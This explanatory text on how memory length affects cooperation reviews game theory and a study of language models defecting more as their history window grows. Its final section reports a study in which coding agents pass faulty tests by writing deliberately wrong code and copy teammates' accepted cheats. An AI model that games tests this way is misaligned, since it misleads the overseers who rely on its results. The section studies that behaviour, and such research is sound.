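For the planners in the previous section, a longer window could not hurt, because an optimal policy can ignore rounds it does not need. A longer window might hurt a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, because the model reads the recent rounds as part of a text prompt, and anything in the prompt can affect its choice. Researchers have tested how the number of rounds shown affects cooperation in repeated dilemmas, where theory gives some idea of what to expect.

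### A long memory against a short one

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage over an opponent with a short one. Suppose that the opponent sees only the recent rounds r, while the player also sees some older rounds o. The player's choices then have the same effect as those of a player who sees only r and cooperates with the average probability

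P(cooperate | r) = Σ P(cooperate | r, o) × P(o | r)

where the sum runs over all possible older rounds. For example, let the opponent have W = 1 and the player W = 2. After a round of mutual cooperation, the player cooperates with probability 0.9 if the round before that was also mutual cooperation, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. If the first case applies 80% of the time, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. A player with W = 1 who always cooperates with probability 0.78 after mutual cooperation produces the same long-run frequency of every outcome, and therefore the same scores. The opponent's move cannot depend on the older round, so the player cannot time its own cooperation to match it.

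A player with W = 1 can fix its opponent's average score. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, the player can do this by cooperating with probability 2/3 if the opponent cooperated in the last round, with probability 1/3 if both defected, and never if only the opponent defected. An opponent who always cooperates gets 3 in two-thirds of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 2. An opponent who always defects gets 5 in a quarter of the rounds and 1 in the rest, which also averages 2. Every other opponent averages 2 as well, including one that remembers 80 rounds.

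Press and Dyson call such rules zero-determinant strategies because they set a determinant in the formula for the scores to zero. Other rules of this kind are extortionate. One guarantees that the player's earnings above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, are three times its opponent's. The opponent does best by cooperating fully, which gives it 1.91 a round and the extortioner 3.73.

### Why a population is different

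Extortion works less well between two extortioners. If each insists on three times the other's surplus, both surpluses must be zero, so each player gets 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that such strategies do not last in an evolving population.

Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, therefore asked which strategies spread, rather than which win a single contest. In their model, players on a network play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Players usually copy a neighbour, with a preference for successful ones, and occasionally adopt a random strategy. The more easily cooperation spreads, the smaller the ratio b/c needed for players to cooperate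 more than half the time. This critical ratio is

(Lτ + 1) / (τ + L)

where τ describes the network and L describes the strategies that players can choose from. For a single round the critical ratio is τ. For endless games without errors and rules that choose each action with certainty, L is 5 if players react to the opponent's last move, and 529/239, or about 2.2, if they react to both players' last moves. On a network with τ = 10, the benefit must therefore be more than 10 times the cost in a one-round game, 3.4 times with the first kind of rule and 1.9 times with the second. L continues to fall as the window grows, so longer memory favours cooperation.

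This result is compatible with Press and Dyson's, although Sun and colleagues present it as a challenge to the view that extended memory offers no advantage. Press and Dyson consider what a longer memory can earn against one fixed short-memory opponent. The equivalent short-memory strategy depends on that opponent, because the average in the formula depends on how often each history occurs. A player who meets many opponents may therefore need a long memory, because a single short-memory rule may not match a long-memory strategy's results against all of them. The theorem also does not apply when every player has a long memory, because it requires a short-memory opponent.

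Other studies support this distinction. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, found that longer-memory strategies can outperform those with W = 1 against several opponents. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, studied "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with copies of themselves but never let an opponent earn more than they do. No strategy with W = 1 can do both. In simulations for *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014), memory length could evolve. Memory length and cooperation grew together in small groups, but memory length hardly changed when the game involved the whole population.

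Sun and colleagues found that shorter memories do better than longer ones when a game is likely to end soon. Errors reduce the benefit of repetition, and any error rate above zero cancels it completely if players react only to the opponent's last move and always in the same way. Still, none of these results suggests that players in a long game should cooperate much less because they can see further back.

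### Seven models and nine window lengths

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested this with language models. (They are a different team from the one behind repeated policy regret.) They used seven models with openly available weights, from Mistral-7B, with 7 billion parameters, to GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion. Copies of the same model played each other in four games:

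- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 200 each if both cooperate and 100 each if both defect. A lone defector gets 300 and a lone cooperator nothing.
- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or pays it into a pool. The pool grows by half, and all three share it equally. Each player gets 1.5 if everybody pays in and 1 if nobody does.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim between 2 and 5. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the lower claimant gains 2 and the higher one loses 2. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
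- In the trust game, both players get 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. Defecting against a cooperator can bring as much as 20.

The prompt listed the choices and payoffs from the last W rounds, with W set to 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80. It also gave the probability of another round, 99%, and the model's goal, which was to maximise its total long-run payoff. The model then wrote out its reasoning and chose an action. Liu and colleagues ran each combination three times, for up to 500 rounds.

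Cooperation is easy to sustain in these conditions. A player who defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 100 once. If the other player then defects forever, the defector loses 100 in every later round, and it can expect 99 more rounds.

The table shows how often the models cooperated in six of the 28 combinations of model and game, in percent:

| Model and game | W = 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
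| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Mistral-7B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 81.7 | 100 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 14.8 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 47.0 | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveller's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 50.2 | 61.9 | 8.0 |

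Seeing one round instead of none usually raised cooperation sharply. This fits the theory, because players who see nothing, like the Q-learning sellers without memory, cannot reward or punish. As the window grew beyond one round, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations, which Liu and colleagues call the memory curse.

GPT-OSS-20B in the Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the clearest cases of the curse. It cooperated almost always at W = 1, about a third of the time at W = 5 and a fifth of the time at W = 80. But the five models other than GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B cooperated in practically every round of that game at every W from 1 to 80, so most of the evidence for the curse comes from the other three games.

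Between W = 2 and W = 80, 15 of the 18 combinations that declined lost more than 20 percentage points. The largest loss was 85 points, while Mistral-7B lost only 3 in the trust game. The remaining ten combinations reportedly stayed at 95% or above, although Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell to 90.2% in the trust game at W = 10. Larger models were not reliably steadier. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest, cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma but almost stopped cooperating in the other three games.

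### How a long record can trap two copies

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, which stays in the prompt for many rounds and makes further defection more likely. If each of two players defects by accident in 1% of rounds, the four choices in a two-round window are all cooperative 96% of the time, but the 160 choices in an 80-round window are all cooperative only 20% of the time. An agent that reacted to any defection in view would be provoked far more often with the longer window.

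Even with a short window, two players who answer defection with defection will keep defecting, because new defections replace the ones that drop out of view. One of them has to try cooperating again, and the models seem more willing to do this when the record of defection is short. Liu and colleagues give examples of Gemma-3-12B's reasoning in the trust game. At W = 2, the model switched to cooperation in round 3 to break a run of defections. At W = 80, it wrote in round 256 that the other player consistently defected, so it would keep defecting too.

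That conclusion would be correct if the other player always defected, whatever Gemma did. But the other player was a copy of the same model with the same 80 rounds in its prompt, so it could draw the same conclusion about Gemma. A long run of mutual defection looks the same whether the opponent would always defect or is only responding to Gemma's defections. A longer run looks like stronger evidence that the opponent will never cooperate, but it can't show which is true because neither player tries cooperating in it.

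Individual runs can also differ widely from the average. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 34.2% of the time in the traveller's dilemma at W = 40, with a standard deviation of 46.6 points across the three runs. These figures fit one run with almost full cooperation and two with almost none. With three runs per combination, such an average is a very rough estimate of how often play gets trapped.

### Changing the record without changing its length

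To find out whether the length of the prompt or its content causes the decline, Liu and colleagues edited the history. They used the trust game with W = 80 and five of the models. The latest X rounds in the prompt were real, and invented rounds of mutual cooperation replaced the rest. Cooperation rates in percent were:

| Model | Real W = 2 | Real W = 80 | 78 invented rounds, 2 real | 40 invented rounds, 40 real |
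|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 | 31.6 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 | 28.5 |

The prompt covers 80 rounds in the last three columns, so length alone cannot explain the differences among them. All five models cooperated more when they saw 78 invented rounds of cooperation along with the two real rounds than when they saw only the two real rounds, so the increase did not come only from removing old defections.

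A second version, for the traveller's dilemma, included both the highest and the lowest claims in the invented rounds, in proportions that matched the models' real play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a purely cooperative history and 3.1% after a mixed one. For Mistral-7B the figures were 52.4% and 28.8%. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in both cases.

In the minority game, random histories had much the same effect as real ones because agents used the history mainly as a shared signal for choosing a row in their tables. The language models, by contrast, respond to what the history contains, but the experiment doesn't establish why. A model may infer from a cooperative record that its partner is trustworthy, or it may simply continue the pattern in the text. Either would produce these results.

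### Mixing long and short windows

Liu and colleagues then paired two copies of each model in the trust game, one with W = 2 and the other with W = 80. The copy with the shorter window cooperated more in all five models, by 10 to 28 percentage points. With Llama-4-Scout-17B, it cooperated 32.3% of the time and the other copy 4.2%. The gap cannot come from one copy having had a luckier start, since both were in the same interaction. It could come partly from the roles, because the trust game gives the two players different payoffs and the copy with the shorter window was player 1 in the reported results.

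The public goods game gave a less uniform picture. These are the overall cooperation rates as copies with W = 80 replaced copies with W = 2:

| Model | No long windows | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 28.2 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.3 | 61.8 | 56.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 64.5 | 59.4 | 60.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |

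Liu and colleagues conclude that even a single agent with a long memory spreads distrust through the group. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B fit this conclusion. But Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated slightly more in mixed groups than in groups where every agent had a short memory, and the differences between groups for Gemma-3-12B are mostly within the variation between runs.

Three runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. GPT-OSS-20B's rate with three long windows is 21.2% in this table, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points, but it was 5.2% in the main experiment with the same game and window.

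### Does reasoning make it worse?

In another test, the models had to give only their action, without written reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B then cooperated in 100% of trust-game rounds at W = 80, compared with 6.9% when it reasoned first. In the traveller's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation rate was 8.0% with reasoning and 85.2% without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning often amplifies the curse, partly because the models use it to list past defections.

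These are the most extreme cases because the comparison uses, for each model, the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation the most. Across all 28 combinations at W = 80, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in seven and lower in four. Some of the 17 differences are only a few points. One of the four exceptions is large, with Gemma-3-12B contributing 53.0% of the time in the public goods game when it reasoned and never when it did not.

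The decline also does not require written reasoning. When told to skip the explanation, GPT-OSS-20B still cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma as W grew, falling from 96.8% at W = 2 to 25.3% at W = 80. However, the GPT-OSS models are trained to reason before answering, so they may have reasoned despite the instruction.

The W = 3 results without reasoning look wrong. Gemma-3-12B contributed 0% of the time in the public goods game at W = 2, 79.2% at W = 3 and 0% again at W = 5. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100%, 60.9% and 100% of the time in the trust game at the same values of W. Several other rates also jump at W = 3, to about the rate that model has with reasoning, so some of those runs may have used the reasoning prompt by mistake.

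### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues also counted words in the models' reasoning, matching forward-looking terms such as "future" and "mutual benefit" and terms of distrust such as "risk" and "betray". At W = 80, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matched words in the steady combinations and 34% in the others. As the window grew, terms of distrust did not become more common, but terms of cooperation became rarer, by 57% for GPT-OSS-20B.

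This is weak evidence about causes, because a model that has chosen to cooperate will naturally write about cooperation. The word lists are also crude. "Consistently" counts as backward-looking, so writing that both players have consistently cooperated lowers a model's score.

A stronger test changed the model itself. Liu and colleagues collected reasoning from the public goods game, and another language model scored how forward-looking it was. They then trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 of the best examples. Its cooperation rates at W = 80 changed as follows:

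| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3 | 100 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100 |

The training examples came only from the first game, so the model did not just memorise which label to choose in each game. Its scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and programming barely changed.

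But 98% of the traces selected for forward-looking reasoning ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught the model to cooperate whether or not it looks ahead. Games against a partner that always defects could separate these possibilities. A model that reasons about the future should eventually stop cooperating with such a partner, while one that has only learned to cooperate would let the partner exploit it. The results above can't separate them because they come from games between copies of the trained model, where two unconditional cooperators would do perfectly.

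The same limitation applies to most of the study. Players that share a model also share its habits, so a window that traps two copies of GPT-OSS-20B might not trap GPT-OSS-20B and a more forgiving partner. The models tested are also small and well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so their cooperation rates are limited evidence of how the strongest would behave. However, Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models cooperated less than others, which suggests that greater capability alone may not remove the problem.

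### People who saw up to four rounds

Liu and colleagues compare their results to an experiment with people. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had 368 university students play a Prisoner's Dilemma in groups of eight. Each player received 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Each round paired the students at random with anonymous partners. They knew their history with a partner only from the screen, which showed what the two had done in their last W meetings, with W between 0 and 4.

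Without history, cooperation fell from about 50% to about 10%. With any history, it eventually rose above 50%. It was highest at W = 2, at about 60% over the last 70 of the 140 rounds analysed, significantly higher than at W = 0 or W = 4.

Ma and colleagues explain the peak with two opposing effects. A longer record makes mutual cooperation more stable. In their fitted model, a student whose partner has cooperated in all W remembered meetings still defects with probability 0.3ᵂ, which is 30% for W = 1, 9% for W = 2 and under 1% for W = 4. On the other hand, students reacted more strongly to defections than to cooperation, and a longer record leaves more room for defections. The model represents this by multiplying the chance of cooperation by

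(share of remembered meetings in which the partner cooperated)^(0.097 W)

If the partner cooperated in half of the rounds, this factor is 0.87 for W = 2 and 0.76 for W = 4. Students who had seen only defection were also more likely to try cooperating again at W = 1 than with longer records.

This resembles the language models' difficulty in recovering from a long run of defections. But Liu and colleagues overstate the result when they cite the experiment as showing that too long a memory overwhelms people with noise. The longest record had four rounds, which is easy to take in, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do with 80. Students at W = 4 still cooperated more than half the time, a much milder decline than GPT-OSS-20B's.

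### Copying a teammate's accepted cheat

What agents see can also spread bad behaviour when there is no opponent to punish. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with language models that write computer programs. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

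Agents working in teams could open a file of the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round, each marked as accepted or rejected. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of the agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The window was one round throughout, so these differences come from what it contained. Vaid also changed the label while keeping the cheat the same. When the file listed the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents copied it. When the file also had a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, 68% copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats before other agents saw them, and 34% of those agents cheated anyway.

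Vaid considers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. The accepted label may act as permission, which is supported by the label's effect. The cheat itself also shows agents a method that works, which is supported by their copying of rejected cheats. A sentence in the instructions saying that programs passing the visible tests are accepted could also prompt cheating when no cheat was in view. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and did not get the sentence.

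Other models reacted differently. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 9% cheated with no accepted cheat in view, and 86% cheated after seeing one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the shares were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in view. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the results do not show how often cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

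Vaid also arranged 256 agents in networks where each saw the previous round's programs from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating spread even though each agent saw only part of the group, because each new cheater's program was shown to its own neighbours in the next round. Three rounds after the first generation of copying, 12% of agents cheated if the honest agents posted warnings, compared with 30% if they stayed silent.

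The timing of warnings also mattered. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat in the file was unlabeled, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

The effect could carry over to a second problem. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty file. When it came in the same conversation, with the first problem still in the prompt, 70% of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.
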